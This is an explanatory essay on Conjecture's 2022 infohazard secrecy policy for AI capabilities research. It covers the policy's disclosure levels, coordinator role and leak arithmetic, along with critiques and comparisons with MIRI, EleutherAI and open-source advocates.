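Conjecture also had a reason for secrecy that did not depend on the danger being real. Many of its researchers had noticed that they avoided new ideas when they did not yet know whether the ideas were safe to share. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussions private. The new policy let them think of an idea first and consider whether to publish it later. The evidence is the researchers' own reports, including those of the people who chose the policy, but it is consistent with Leahy's wish for a workplace where secrecy is an ordinary request.

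MIRI and Conjecture disagreed about what short timelines imply. MIRI thought that the danger of its ideas spilling over into capabilities research mattered less if AGI was close, because abstract theory would not have time to influence how people built it. Many of its staff thought short timelines at least plausible, but the organisation did not want a plan that was safe only if timelines were short. Conjecture treated short timelines as a reason for secrecy. This makes sense because Conjecture was experimenting on the same kind of networks that the leading companies were building, so those companies could use a useful trick in their next training run.

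MIRI expected non-disclosure by default to make it substantially harder to recruit researchers, get scientific feedback and show donors that its work deserved support. It said these drawbacks were why it had not adopted the policy years earlier. It also said it was not claiming that its reasoning should persuade anyone else in its position.

### Kosoy's call for a shared policy

In a September 2020 post, Vanessa Kosoy asked how researchers should decide which results to publish, a question MIRI's announcement had left open. She argued that individuals could not reasonably settle this alone, because the answer depends on how AI progress works as well as on technical details. Organisations might already have internal rules, but as far as she knew they did not share or coordinate them.

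Kosoy thought the case for secrecy depended on the stage of AGI development. She distinguished a "midgame", in which no single group is likely to reach safe AGI on its own, from an "endgame", in which one might. In the midgame, she thought, safe AGI is a collective effort and researchers should publish most of their results. The case for secrecy grows stronger in the endgame. She also thought some results were worth publishing even though they would bring AGI sooner, if they made a good outcome more likely.

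One reader suggested that a researcher who makes a small contribution should publish a result if it adds more alignment per unit of capability than the rest of the world's research does on average. The reader assumed that alignment and capabilities are two quantities, each with an unknown threshold, and that the future depends on which threshold the world crosses first.

Kosoy replied that this could mislead a group whose work is usually much better than average. For example, research in general might produce one unit of alignment for every ten units of capability, while the group usually produces eight. If the group then got a result that produced two, it would pass the reader's test, but publishing it would bring the capabilities threshold closer and leave less time for the group's better work. She added that if the world is heading for failure on average, pushing it further in the average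 direction reduces its chance of being saved by luck.

Conjecture's policy partly meets her request. It gives researchers a procedure and a person to ask, and Kosoy was among those who commented on it before publication. But it has no test like the one she and the reader were discussing, for how much alignment progress justifies a given amount of capability progress.

### When it pays to wait

The argument from irreversibility, that a company that waits can still publish later, is not decisive. Waiting is useful only if someone learns something in the meantime that could change the decision, and it also has drawbacks that can't be reversed.

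A simple model makes the conditions clearer. Let *p* be the probability that a new result is harmful, *H* the harm it would cause if published, and *B* the benefit of promptly publishing a harmless one. A review catches a share *q* of the harmful results. For a share *r* of those, the harm happens anyway, because other people find and publish the same thing. Waiting for the review wastes a share *d* of the benefit from harmless results. Holding everything for review is then better than publishing immediately if:

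*p* × *q* × (1 − *r*) × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *d* × *B*

In an invented example, one result in 20 is harmful, review catches 80% of the harmful ones, others rediscover half of those, and the delay loses a tenth of the benefit of good results. Delaying publication for review is then worthwhile if the harm from a bad result is more than about five times the benefit of a good one. Anyone who believes that faster AI progress could lead to catastrophe will think this condition is easily met. If others rediscover 90% of the harmful results, the harm has to be about 24 times the benefit. If the review never happens and everything stays private, the harm has to be about 38 times the benefit, even if others rediscover only half of the harmful results.

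Conjecture's own reasoning suggests that the review is difficult. The company wanted a cautious default because people usually cannot tell in advance which results are dangerous. If so, reviewers may not be able to tell either, and research can stay secret permanently without anyone having decided that it should. The review also has to be quick, but a commenter from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, warned Conjecture that consulting trusted outsiders tends to take months when people expect days.

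A small example from the April question-and-answer session illustrates the risk. Someone asked whether today's interpretability tools would work on more general AI systems, and how. Leahy said he expected so, but that explaining why might be infohazardous and he wanted to put his answer through internal review first. Another reader later asked whether the review had happened and what it had found, and received no reply in the thread. Conjecture may well have reviewed the answer and decided to keep it private, but the reader who asked had no way of knowing.

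Delaying publication matters most for alignment results, which are useful only if other people have time to build on them. MIRI listed this as a consideration against its own policy, along with the risk that others would waste effort duplicating the work. Short timelines make delay more serious. By November 2022, Conjecture had concluded that it was publishing too slowly, which it blamed on a desire for polish, not on its infohazard rules. It decided to release rougher work sooner, except for infohazards, and said that the field had many short experiments and much unpublished research that "really should be shared".

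A researcher deciding whether to withhold a finding has to guess whether others will soon rediscover it. In a 2020 abstract on handling information hazards, Michael Aird proposed judging information by its "potency" and its "counterfactual rarity", roughly how much it could do and how few people would otherwise have it. A large but obvious improvement has high potency but low rarity, and secrecy may delay it by only a few months. Conjecture's case for secrecy was strongest when a finding was powerful, hard to rediscover, and of little use to alignment researchers. A trick for training networks more cheaply could meet all three conditions, while a new way of making models do what their users want would probably fail the last one.

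## How the secrecy policy worked

Until the summer of 2022, people at Conjecture had only discussed secrecy informally. On 29 July, Leahy, Black and their colleagues Chris Scammell and Andrea Miotti posted a written policy on LessWrong, copied word for word from an internal document. It bound employees, interns and outside collaborators, but did not apply to anything they had said earlier.

Conjecture published the rules partly so that others could hold it to them. The company thought that organisations training large models had to be extremely cautious about advancing capabilities, and it wrote "shame on us if we break this principle". It also acknowledged that reviewers had disagreed about parts of the draft, and asked readers to suggest improvements.

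The policy was meant to prevent leaks, especially accidental ones. Conjecture left defence against spies to later policies and kept the details of its computer security out of the published text. Most of the rules therefore concern ordinary habits, such as where people store files and what they tell a stranger who asks about their work.

### What counted as a hazard

Because the policy covered only information that would speed up the development of general AI, managers could not use it to hide a dispute with an investor. To hide other kinds of information later, they would have to extend the policy's scope explicitly. Staff could point to this limit, but outsiders could not check whether the company respected it.

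Conjecture gave staff five examples of presumptive hazards. Three were new ways of training networks faster, in the form of code, a technique or a theory. The other two were that the company had used an already published technique for this purpose and that it was interested in doing so.

The examples about published techniques are the most demanding. An engineer stuck on a bug in a published method for faster training would break the rule by asking for help in a public channel on EleutherAI's Discord server, which the policy classed as a public outlet, because the question would reveal that Conjecture was using the method. This could be a real inconvenience, since engineers solve many problems by asking such questions. Read literally, the rule also covers methods that every laboratory already uses, even though mentioning them would hardly draw attention.

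All five examples concern the speed of training. None covers a technique like chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a trained model better at solving problems without changing its training, and which Leahy said EleutherAI had kept quiet for a time. A Conjecture researcher who discovered something similar would have had to rely on the general definition.

### Secret, private and public

Each project had a disclosure level of secret, private or public. Secret projects had a precise list of people who knew about them, which could include outsiders. Private projects were open to whole groups, such as everyone at Conjecture, or Conjecture and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Staff could not post private information on LessWrong or put it in a paper. They could share public information with anyone, although Conjecture still asked them to use discretion.

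Conjecture asked staff to use the private level sparingly because its boundaries were fuzzy. Unlike a list of names, a description like "the alignment community" does not make clear whether a particular person may hear something. The company kept the level anyway because it could not track every conversation with collaborators.

The labels usually applied to whole projects or repositories (stores of code and files) instead of single ideas, because an administrator can lock a folder but can't easily keep track of ideas. As a result, harmless details inside a secret project became secret too. Conjecture accepted this because it wanted fewer secrets to manage.

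Every secret or private project had an access document that recorded who knew about the project and which facts its members had "whitelisted", or agreed to share with more people. Conjecture acknowledged that the document was a small security risk, since anyone who stole it would learn whom to approach. Apart from this document, staff were supposed to discuss these projects aloud and avoid writing about them where possible.

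Secrecy also applied inside the company, where the rule was "need to know". Ideally, someone without a reason to know would not find out how many secret projects there were, who worked on them or what they were about.

### The coordinator

The exception was the infohazard coordinator, Leahy, who had access to every secret and private project. If he could not do the job, it passed to Alfour, then Black, then a colleague identified in the policy as Adam. The version on Conjecture's website gives the order of succession by job title, starting with the chief executive, but still has the four names in a passage about leaks.

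The coordinator answered questions, helped to set standards and settled unclear cases. The role also had a strategic purpose, because Conjecture thought whoever was running the company should have an overview of what it was working on and what it had deliberately left alone. In joint projects, the other organisation's coordinator would have access too.

### One project, from idea to publication

An invented example shows how the rules worked together. Ana, an interpretability researcher at Conjecture, works on a public project led by Tom. She changes one layer of a small language model to make its internal parts easier to tell apart, and notices that it now reaches the same quality in two-thirds of the usual training time.

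Ana should treat her discovery as hazardous until she has checked with Tom in person. She then asks Leahy to make it a secret project. Only Leahy has to agree, and he is expected to say yes unless he can show that the matter is too complicated to accept immediately. Conjecture wanted any new project that could "conceivably" lead to capabilities progress to start as a secret.

Leahy and Tom, who will also lead the secret project, go through four questions:

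- What information does the project cover?
- In what form does the information already exist?
- Who knows about it, and who should?
- Which disclosure level do they propose?

Ana's results are in a notebook and a shared online document, so Tom moves both into a folder that only he, Ana and Leahy can open. Conjecture warned its staff that Google Docs keeps old versions, so deleting the sensitive paragraph from the shared document would not be enough. Tom then writes an access document listing the same three names.

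Ana needs an engineer, Priya, to test the change on a larger model. She suggests to Tom that they add Priya, and they give the other members a chance to object. If anyone objects, Leahy decides. If nobody does, he can still veto Priya, but is supposed to do so only if he has private information about why adding her would be a bad idea.

Priya joins, and the test works. Colleagues on the original project now want to use Ana's method to study other networks. The four members can whitelist the fact that a model's parts can be separated in some way like this, if all of them, including Leahy, agree and record it in the access document. That fact then becomes private, so colleagues can discuss it but not publish it. The members cannot safely whitelist the method itself, because the change that would help Ana's colleagues with interpretability also makes the model train faster, as anyone who tried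 it would see.

A year later another laboratory publishes a similar trick, and Ana sees little reason to keep hers secret. To change it from secret to private, she needs the agreement of Tom, Priya and Leahy. They decide to share it with all of Conjecture and with Redwood, and record both groups in the access document. Before telling a researcher at Redwood, Ana has to check whether anyone there already knows. She then has to explain the hazard and who else has access, and tell her colleagues at Conjecture that she has shared it.

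To publish the finding, Ana again needs every member's agreement. The members must also consult trusted people outside the company and get approval from "a strong majority" of those people. In July 2022 Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and three alignment researchers, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, but had not confirmed anyone. The version on the company's website keeps the requirement but names no reviewers. Conjecture did not define a strong majority or say how many people it would ask. Reviewers would have to learn about the finding to judge it, so asking permission to publish would spread the secret a little.

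The policy treated publication as the final, irreversible step. Conjecture advised against trying to make public information private again, allowing it only for particularly sensitive information, and warned that trying to hide something can draw attention to it.

Making a project secret was much easier than releasing it. Ana needed one person's agreement to keep the project secret, but she needed the agreement of three colleagues and a panel of outsiders to publish it. Any one of the colleagues could block her indefinitely. This fits Leahy's view that a company can publish later but can never take a publication back. However, Conjecture set no deadline for reconsidering a decision to keep a project secret. Project leaders had to review access documents every quarter, but only to keep the names and whitelisted facts current and useful.

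### What small groups change

Conjecture justified keeping secrets in small groups, or silos, by calculating that if 30 staff were each 95% likely to keep a secret, all of them would do so only 21% of the time.

Suppose that each person is 95% reliable and that the company has six secrets. It divides its 30 staff into six groups of five, and each group knows one secret. The probability that a particular secret survives is:

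0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The probability that all six survive is:

0.77⁶ ≈ 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

The company is therefore at least as likely to have a leak as if it had told everyone everything, but silos reduce the damage from each leak. If everyone knows all six secrets and a careless person gives all of them away, an average of 4.7 secrets get out. With silos the average is 1.4.

But if each careless person lets slip a single secret, chosen at random, an average of 1.3 or 1.4 secrets get out with or without silos. Silos help most against someone who would reveal everything, for example by publishing the contents of a shared drive.

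Silos might also make people more reliable. Conjecture pointed out that it is easier to keep track of one secret than a hundred. If having one secret instead of six raised everyone's reliability from 95% to 99%, the chance of no leak would rise from 21% to 74%. This is perhaps the best argument for silos, though the company gave no evidence of how large the effect is.

Leahy, the coordinator, weakens the protection because he belongs to every group. If he joins each of the six groups as an extra member, the chance that a particular secret is kept falls only slightly, from 77% to 74%. But a single mistake by him could expose all six secrets.

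Silos also help less if people's lapses are not independent, since one badly configured folder can expose a whole team's work. If all lapses had a common cause, so that either everyone kept the secrets or nobody did, the chance of no leak would be 95% instead of 21%, but silos would give no protection because a failure in one would mean a failure in all. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so the arithmetic overstates the chance of a leak at a given level of individual reliability but leaves out the possibility of losing everything at once.

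A single unreliable person can make a large difference. If 29 people each have a 99% chance of keeping a secret and one has a 50% chance, there is a 37% chance that all 30 keep it. That would rise to 75% if the last person were certain to keep quiet. A silo works well here because it limits that person to one project.

Conjecture also didn't specify the period over which people are 95% reliable. If 95% applies to a single year, a group of five has a 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, chance of keeping its secret for five years. Even a small group would then probably fail over the five years in which Leahy thought AGI might arrive. If 95% applies to all five years, the group's chance is 77%. The percentages were illustrations, so these calculations don't estimate Conjecture's actual risk.

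### Talking to outsiders

Staff had to keep secrets without lying about having them, which Conjecture called "meta-honesty". They should not volunteer that they were keeping a secret, but if asked directly, they should say that they followed a policy of hiding things and explain why. Leahy had already done something similar in April, when he told a questioner that explaining his answer might be infohazardous.

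Conjecture told staff, for example, to describe its public projects if a researcher from another organisation asked about its work at a conference. Staff could add that the company also had private and secret projects, even if they were not part of any. This is sensible, because if everyone gives the same answer, it doesn't reveal who knows a secret.

If someone at a social event mentioned an idea close to a secret project, the employee could listen but not contribute, even if the two might never meet again. The hardest case was a stranger discussing such an idea in public. Conjecture advised staff to raise the risk with the stranger only if they were confident they wouldn't give anything away, and otherwise to ask the project lead and the coordinator first. The stranger would learn from even a careful warning that someone at an AI company thinks the idea is powerful.

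Conjecture also advised staff, though not formally as part of the policy, that it was usually easier and safer to avoid implying that an infohazard existed and to talk about other work. This is compatible with meta-honesty, but only because most people do not ask directly. An outsider might discuss Conjecture's public research and leave without knowing that other research existed.

One LessWrong reader suggested writing approved statements in advance, so that staff could rehearse them and colleagues could check that they gave nothing away, but conceded that the collection itself would be highly sensitive. Another asked what to do when trying to convince a friend that AGI timelines are short. The best evidence for short timelines is often a recent advance in capabilities, so someone who follows the policy strictly may have to withhold their most convincing evidence. No one in the thread answered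 the question.

### Breaches of the policy

Conjecture asked present and future employees and interns to sign non-disclosure agreements that repeated the policy. Anyone who intentionally broke it, including senior managers, would lose their job immediately. Between organisations, the main sanction was reputational. Conjecture thought the alignment field was small enough for a leak to damage someone's reputation permanently.

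Leahy would decide whether a breach was intentional, and the process would be open to everyone who knew the secret. If Leahy was under suspicion, Alfour would decide. The company said it might bring in outside reviewers for such serious cases.

Conjecture promised to be especially lenient about mistakes during the first few months and asked staff to report them quickly so that it could improve the rules. It would not fire anyone for raising a concern in good faith unless the leak was particularly egregious. Anyone who accidentally shared a secret was supposed to tell the project lead and the coordinator before going back to the people who had heard it.

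The distinction matters because a company can contain only the leaks it knows about, and people will hide their mistakes if they expect to be punished. But the employee had to trust Leahy's judgement of their intent. Conjecture said that he put his reputation at stake in each decision, but only people who already knew the secret could see how he had decided.

The whole team was supposed to discuss the policy every quarter, looking for rules that were unclear or contradictory. Employees could also suggest changes at any time.

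### The toll on staff

Conjecture's staff were generally young, and most were immigrants, so they socialized mainly with colleagues. They spent much of that time talking about projects and ideas. Someone on a secret project could not do this freely, even with the person at the next desk. Conjecture acknowledged that this could take an emotional toll.

Conjecture wrote that staff should embrace the difficulty of secrecy, that trying to ease it might make things worse, and that the company should by default avoid hiring people who struggled to keep secrets. But it also accepted that it could not screen for this perfectly, because most people don't know in advance how they will cope.

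Conjecture also had a practical reason to care about staff wellbeing, since a stressed or isolated person is more likely to reveal secrets. It thought the risk was greater if someone's main project was secret, if the project was long or frightening, or if trusted friends were not part of it. The company considered giving people some open work alongside their secret work. It also considered adding a trusted person to each silo, who would know the general outline but no technical details and could offer emotional support. It guaranteed neither measure. Two staff members volunteered to listen to people who would rather not go to the founders.

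By the company's own arithmetic, the support person would be worth including. If everyone is 95% reliable, adding a sixth person to a group of five lowers its chance of keeping the secret from 77% to 74%. But if the support person raises the others' reliability to 96%, the group is as safe as before and its members are less lonely.

Conjecture told staff not to brag about secret work, especially to romantic interests. An employee might have good reason to trust their partner, but telling the partner a secret meant that every colleague on the project had to trust the partner too. If it was important enough, the employee could ask the team to add the partner to the access list.

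Conjecture also tried to stop knowing secrets from becoming a mark of status. It pointed out that a junior engineer might know things a senior engineer did not.

### Objections to the design

The longest criticism on LessWrong came from the Lightcone commenter who had warned that consulting outsiders tends to take months. They found the document thoughtful but objected to the rule that every member must agree before a secret becomes private, arguing that consensus is too slow for an organisation that needs to move fast. They preferred giving the decision to one person or letting a fixed number of members veto it.

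Besides speed, Conjecture had to consider that under a consensus rule, the most cautious member effectively decides. This is reasonable if one wrong release could do irreversible harm and the cautious member may have noticed something the others missed. It is much less reasonable if that member is just anxious or has stopped thinking about the project.

Another reader noticed that the more people knew a secret, the harder it became to declassify. If each person is independently 95% likely to agree to a release, a group of five agrees unanimously 77% of the time, but a group of 30 does so only 21% of the time. (Colleagues persuade each other, so the real figures would probably be higher.) Widely known secrets are also the most likely to have leaked already, so the rule gave the strongest protection to the secrets least worth protecting. The reader called this a minor bug and wanted the number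 of required approvals to grow more slowly than the group.

To keep outside reviewers from holding up a release, the Lightcone commenter suggested making them voters who promise to reply within a month or so. The commenter also proposed deadlines for the coordinator, who might otherwise hold up every project while busy with something else:

| Request | Suggested time to answer |
|---|---|
| May I tell this person about a private project? | The same day, ideally within three hours |
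| May we add someone to a secret project? | Two days |
| May we change the disclosure level? | Five working days, then two weeks from the request to refuse or start the change |

Conjecture had set no deadlines, and its coordinator was also its chief executive. The suggested deadlines would not have weakened anyone's control over a secret, so this may be the easiest criticism to accept.

The same commenter worried that Leahy would have nobody to talk to about the company's strategy, since no one else knew all of its secrets, and recommended that two people know everything. Safety researchers later made a different complaint, that the policy gave Leahy too much power. Going by Conjecture's arithmetic, a second person would probably have added little risk. Having one would also have made the order of succession more practical. Under the actual policy, if Leahy had suddenly become unavailable,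 Alfour would presumably have had to ask colleagues whether they were working on secret projects.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Conjecture also posted the policy, feared that reduced communication inside the company could do more harm than the leaks it prevented, but assumed that the company had already weighed this. Conjecture had recognised the problem but did not publish an estimate of either harm. Nobody from the company replied to these objections in the comments on either forum.

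The policy's most serious gap was that it had no test for deciding whether an idea was hazardous. One reader wanted guidance on whether to treat a particular idea as an infohazard, and why. That reader found only the five examples and a procedure, and concluded that the decision was up to the project leads and the coordinator.

Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, made the same criticism. Conjecture had described how the levels relate to each other but not which technologies belong in each. Kembery thought that relying on the coordinator's discretion was unlikely to work at a larger scale, and objected that the coordinator was not accountable for errors. The policy covered a coordinator who leaked on purpose, but it had no procedure for one who classified something badly, for example by releasing a dangerous idea or withholding a useful one. Kembery considered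 the policy's naivety understandable because there was little precedent.

The missing test made the defaults hard to apply. Conjecture wanted a project to start as secret if it could conceivably advance capabilities. Yet Leahy thought that serious work on aligning current systems was almost guaranteed to produce such advances, which would make nearly every project of that kind secret. Conjecture also told staff that they could discuss an idea openly if it was useful for alignment and unlikely to improve capabilities, but that they should treat it as risky if they had any doubt. Two careful researchers could follow these instructions and classify the same idea differently.

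Conjecture wrote in July 2022 that it would produce better guidelines for assigning levels after trying the policy for some months. The shorter version of the policy on its website omits that promise and has no such guidelines.

### A committee instead of a coordinator

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposed a different approach, in which a committee decides what safety researchers may withhold. The committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and at least one outside expert. When a claim is used to justify deployment or governance decisions, the committee would have to be a formal body with standing members and recorded minutes.

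The members have to sign a form that covers five points:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the harm is and how large it might be
- whether some other measure, such as removing details or giving access only to vetted researchers, would reduce the risk
- how much they will disclose
- a date or condition for reconsidering the decision

If any of these is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction. In Ana's case, Leahy had to justify refusing to make her project secret, but under Navaie's procedure the people who wanted secrecy would have to justify it. They would also have to set the date that Conjecture's policy lacked, so that a finding could not stay secret just because everyone had forgotten it.

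Navaie would also publish a log entry for each restriction, listing the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsideration and the names of the committee members. Anyone could challenge the restriction, and a new committee would review it. At least half of its members must not have taken part in the original decision.

This would make the decision-makers far more accountable than Leahy was, but Conjecture would have had to give up part of its policy to adopt it. It did not want outsiders to know even that it was interested in a published training method. A log entry about a withheld technique for faster training would reveal to competitors that such a technique exists, and EleutherAI's members had argued that knowing something is possible can be most of the secret. A vaguer entry would reveal less but also leave outsiders less to challenge.

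Navaie's form does not fully solve the problem of judging ideas, either. Reviewers must write down how likely and how serious the harm is, but the form does not specify how much harm justifies secrecy. Ana's committee would still have to decide whether cutting training time by a third was dangerous enough to outweigh the loss to interpretability research. With the form, though, it would have to give its reasons and sign them.

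## How far the policy broke with EleutherAI, and how open-source advocates saw it

Leahy has repeatedly denied that he changed his mind about openness when he founded Conjecture. In April 2022 he described the company's policy as a small change from EleutherAI's practice. In 2023 an online author wrote that Conjecture marked a change in Leahy's beliefs. Leahy replied that it was "not a deep shift in my beliefs about open sourcing", and the author accepted the correction and removed the phrase.

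Leahy was talking about his beliefs. The working rules of the two organisations differed on almost every point:

| | EleutherAI, 2020–2022 | Conjecture, from July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| New ideas | People discussed them in public channels | Anything that could conceivably advance capabilities started as a secret |
| Code | Members published their training code | Code that trains networks faster was a presumptive hazard |
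| Trained models | Members released models weaker than those others already had | The company kept models private unless it found a case for release |
| Who decided | Members, with no formal procedure | Every member of the project, the coordinator and trusted outsiders |
| Where people worked | A chat server open to anyone | Restricted folders and conversations in person |
| Doubtful findings | Members used their own judgement | Staff treated them as hazardous until they had checked |

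Conjecture's break with EleutherAI is clearest in how it treated code. Along with its models, EleutherAI published GPT-NeoX, a framework for training large language models. Conjecture did not want outsiders to know even that it was using a published technique for faster training, and publishing a training framework reveals which techniques it contains. If Leahy and Black had written GPT-NeoX at Conjecture, it would presumably have started as a secret project.

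In a 2022 interview with the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that promotes open-source software, Leahy recalled that when EleutherAI started, only a few dozen people in the world really knew how to train large models, all of them at large corporations. He thought a few hundred did by 2022, and said that libraries released by Nvidia, Microsoft and Facebook had made the engineering easier. EleutherAI wanted people outside the big companies to have this ability, but by Conjecture's reasoning, each new group that could train large models was another possible competitor in the race to AGI.

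EleutherAI was an exception in working publicly, so the change of setting was less unusual than it looks. Phang and colleagues believed that it was the only major research lab to work mainly in public. They compared it with three other open groups. BigScience, the collaboration that built the open model BLOOM, coordinated its work on an invitation-only Slack workspace. LAION, which publishes datasets of images, had a public Discord server but did much of its research on a second, private one until the work was ready to show people. The ML Collective was more a hub for connecting researchers than a lab.

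When Leahy and Black began holding their discussions in private, they were doing what most researchers do, including many who release everything they finish. Conjecture went further by keeping secrets from its own staff and requiring approval from outsiders before publishing work it had marked as private.

### The claim of continuity

The best evidence for Leahy's account is EleutherAI's 2021 post on releasing models, in which the members ruled out publishing a truly unprecedented one. They wrote it before Conjecture existed, so they can't have added the limit to make the company's policy look consistent. In 2023, Leahy likewise said that EleutherAI had released specific models for specific reasons, at least while he was in charge, and had never released anything that would push the frontier.

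Leahy wrote in 2023 that EleutherAI's members had delayed several discoveries, or never released them, because they were infohazards. This claim is harder to check. He has named chain-of-thought prompting as one of these discoveries, but he could hardly name those he still considers dangerous.

He also claimed less in his earlier account. In April 2022 he praised the community for not pushing every interesting discovery, which is different from keeping discoveries secret. If members discussed an idea in a public channel and then dropped it, a patient reader could still find it.

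Leahy also seems to have become a little less confident about releasing models. In June 2021 EleutherAI's members were "quite certain" that release would do more good than harm. A year or so later, he told the Open Source Initiative that for current language models the optimists had "somewhat of an upper hand", and that EleutherAI's work might have had undesirable downstream effects. He still defended the releases and recommended EleutherAI's models to anyone who wanted to start interpretability research.

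This is compatible with Conjecture's decision to keep its models private, because EleutherAI's case for release depended on staying behind the leading companies, while Conjecture wanted to train models close to the state of the art. But Conjecture's default of keeping models private also covered small ones that others had long since overtaken. EleutherAI's members would have been inclined to publish such a model, while Conjecture would have kept it private unless someone argued for releasing it.

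Leahy's principle of judging each case on its merits survived the move, but it affects only the cases that somebody judges. Suppose a group has 100 ideas in a year and time to assess 20. EleutherAI and Conjecture might reach the same verdict on all 20, but the other 80 would be public at EleutherAI and private at Conjecture. Since most ideas in a busy research group never get a formal assessment, the default for unassessed ideas probably matters more than the principle.

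Other people have described the move differently from Leahy. In June 2023 the podcast Clearer Thinking introduced him as having left the "volunteer, open-source Eleuther model" for a "closed-source model", which accurately described how he worked. Leahy's reply in 2023 was about what he believed. Some safety researchers doubted that too, citing his changes of position on releasing models as a reason not to rely on the policy.

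### Leo Gao's part in both

In July 2022, Conjecture thanked Leo Gao, who had founded EleutherAI with Leahy and Black, for feedback on its secrecy policy. That October, Gao and four co-authors published EleutherAI's paper praising research done in public.

The acknowledgement doesn't show that Gao agreed with the policy, especially as Conjecture said its reviewers had disagreed about parts of it. But he could have agreed with it without contradiction. Phang and colleagues urged researchers to do more of their work in the open, but wrote that EleutherAI's recipe might not suit every organisation. They were also writing about open collaboration, and deliberately set aside the question of publishing the finished models. Someone could think that a volunteer community should work in public but that a company training models close to the frontier should not.

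The paper and the policy differ on how to handle ideas that might be dangerous, with EleutherAI trusting its community's norms and Conjecture writing rules. Each approach suited its organisation, since EleutherAI had no formal membership and so nobody it could bind by contract or dismiss.

### Stability AI and the end of Leahy's leadership

Leahy continued to help lead EleutherAI for most of Conjecture's first year. In early 2023, EleutherAI's members announced in *The View from 30,000 Feet* that he and Black were stepping down. Leahy wrote that AI was advancing rapidly, that the alignment problem was far from solved, and that he was "now needed elsewhere". He mentioned no disagreement about openness.

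Leahy said he was handing full control to trusted friends. Stella Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit would run the new non-profit institute, and more than twenty regular contributors were by then working full-time on research. In the same announcement, the members said they had no intention of restricting access to the server or hiding their research from the public. Leahy joined the institute's board, alongside Colin Raffel, a researcher at the University of North Carolina.

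Emad Mostaque founded Stability AI, a London company best known for Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. In February 2023 he said that EleutherAI had basically split in two, with the people working on capabilities at Stability AI and the people working on alignment at Conjecture.

This has some basis. EleutherAI says members of its community contributed to Stable Diffusion. Safety researchers who criticised Leahy in 2023 said Stability AI also recruited much of its first team from EleutherAI's server, employed some of EleutherAI's key staff, and supplied much of the group's computing power.

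But Mostaque's account leaves out EleutherAI itself, which carried on with a larger full-time staff than before and planned more alignment and interpretability projects. Stability AI also did not grow out of EleutherAI. In the Weights & Biases interview *Emad Mostaque Stable Diffusion Stability AI and What's Next*, Mostaque said that he had set up the company to do AI work on COVID-19, and that when it got going properly it began by supporting communities such as EleutherAI and LAION. Some EleutherAI members went to Conjecture and Stability AI, while others had founded MedARC, which worked on medical uses of AI, and CarperAI, which trained models using human feedback.

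The boundaries between EleutherAI and its offshoots were blurred. In October 2022 Phang and colleagues described CarperAI as a research lab within EleutherAI. A few months later, EleutherAI's members listed it among the organisations that people had left EleutherAI to start, and in 2023 Leahy insisted that it was an independent descendant. An idea that came up on the server could reach any of these groups, each with its own view of what to publish, while Conjecture's secrecy policy bound only the people who joined Conjecture.

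### What open-source advocates said about secrecy

Open-source advocates seem to have published very little about the policy itself, probably in part because Conjecture announced it on AI-risk forums that few of them used. Conjecture was also a small company with no well-known model to withhold, so it was a much less obvious target for criticism than OpenAI.

Stefano Maffulli didn't ask about Conjecture's secrecy rule in the Open Source Initiative interview, though it would have been a natural occasion to raise it. He introduced Conjecture as a startup doing interesting research on AI safety, and he was openly sceptical of OpenAI's claim that it kept its models behind an online service for safety reasons. He did ask whether Leahy was afraid of what people might do with the models that EleutherAI had released.

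Leahy answered that of course he was, and that scientists are responsible for the effects of their work. He said that some groups loosely associated with EleutherAI believed everything should be public, which he strongly disagreed with. People had once feared electricity, and he was glad the optimists had won that argument, but he did not think this meant anyone should publish everything about nuclear weapons. He expected that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous AI system, and hoped that its makers would still be able to hold it back by then.

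This is close to the argument Shlegeris had made to Leahy in 2019, and Leahy was now making it on an open-source organisation's podcast. The same reasoning also supports non-disclosure by default, although he did not mention that policy.

Biderman made the fullest case against secrecy in 2023, when she was EleutherAI's executive director. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a written statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, she warned of the dangers of a growing trend towards secrecy and privatisation. She asked for public funding and clearer copyright law, and criticised large technology companies but did not mention Conjecture.

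She argued first that open models are easier to scrutinize. Anyone can search the training data of EleutherAI's models, so a researcher can check whether an output is new or repeated from that data. Outsiders cannot do this with closed models, and she said that companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested the models' limits. She thought the safety filters on commercial models did much more to make the models look safe than to make them safe.

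Biderman's argument applies less to Conjecture than to the companies she had in mind. She objected to AI systems that many people use but no outsider can inspect, while Conjecture mostly kept its models for internal research. Her point does apply to Conjecture's promises, though, because outsiders could not check whether it was withholding dangerous findings or merely unimpressive ones.

Her second argument was that withholding a model wastes its benefits. In June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model that could solve mathematical problems, but did not let mathematicians use it. Google and several academics then built another system, Baldur, on Minerva, and the academics lost access to it when the project ended. EleutherAI set out to reproduce Minerva and had released its first mathematical models by the time of Biderman's statement. She wrote that a dozen academics thanked her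 when she mentioned the effort at a workshop.

The example is good evidence that secrecy holds back useful research by people outside the company. It also suggests that secrecy delays others only briefly, since another group had released models of the same kind by the following year. But Google had published a description of Minerva, so EleutherAI's members knew that such a model was possible and roughly how to build it. Conjecture's policy would have kept that information secret too.

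Biderman and Conjecture disagree most sharply about progress. She told the Senate that open researchers were the core engine of innovation in AI. Her examples, which she presented as reasons to fund open research, included key innovations in training efficiency and model design. Conjecture listed almost the same examples for its staff as things they must keep secret. Biderman's statement doesn't discuss whether faster progress might be dangerous, so it doesn't answer Conjecture's central argument. But it shows what would be lost if every laboratory adopted Conjecture's rule.

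### The debate with George Hotz

In 2023 Leahy began campaigning publicly for limits on powerful AI, and later against building superintelligence at all. Open-source supporters objected to his campaigning much more loudly than they had to Conjecture's secrecy. George Hotz, a programmer famous for hacking the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, debated him for about an hour and a half in 2023. They argued about AI risk in general and did not discuss the secrecy policy.

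Hotz feared a world in which one person or a small group had superintelligent AI and nobody else did, but he did not fear the technology itself. He compared such a world to a chicken farm, where one man rules many chickens because he is more intelligent. He wanted to spread AI as widely as possible so that no system could dominate the others. EleutherAI holds a milder version of this view, and argues that decisions about the technology should not belong only to the employees of a few companies.

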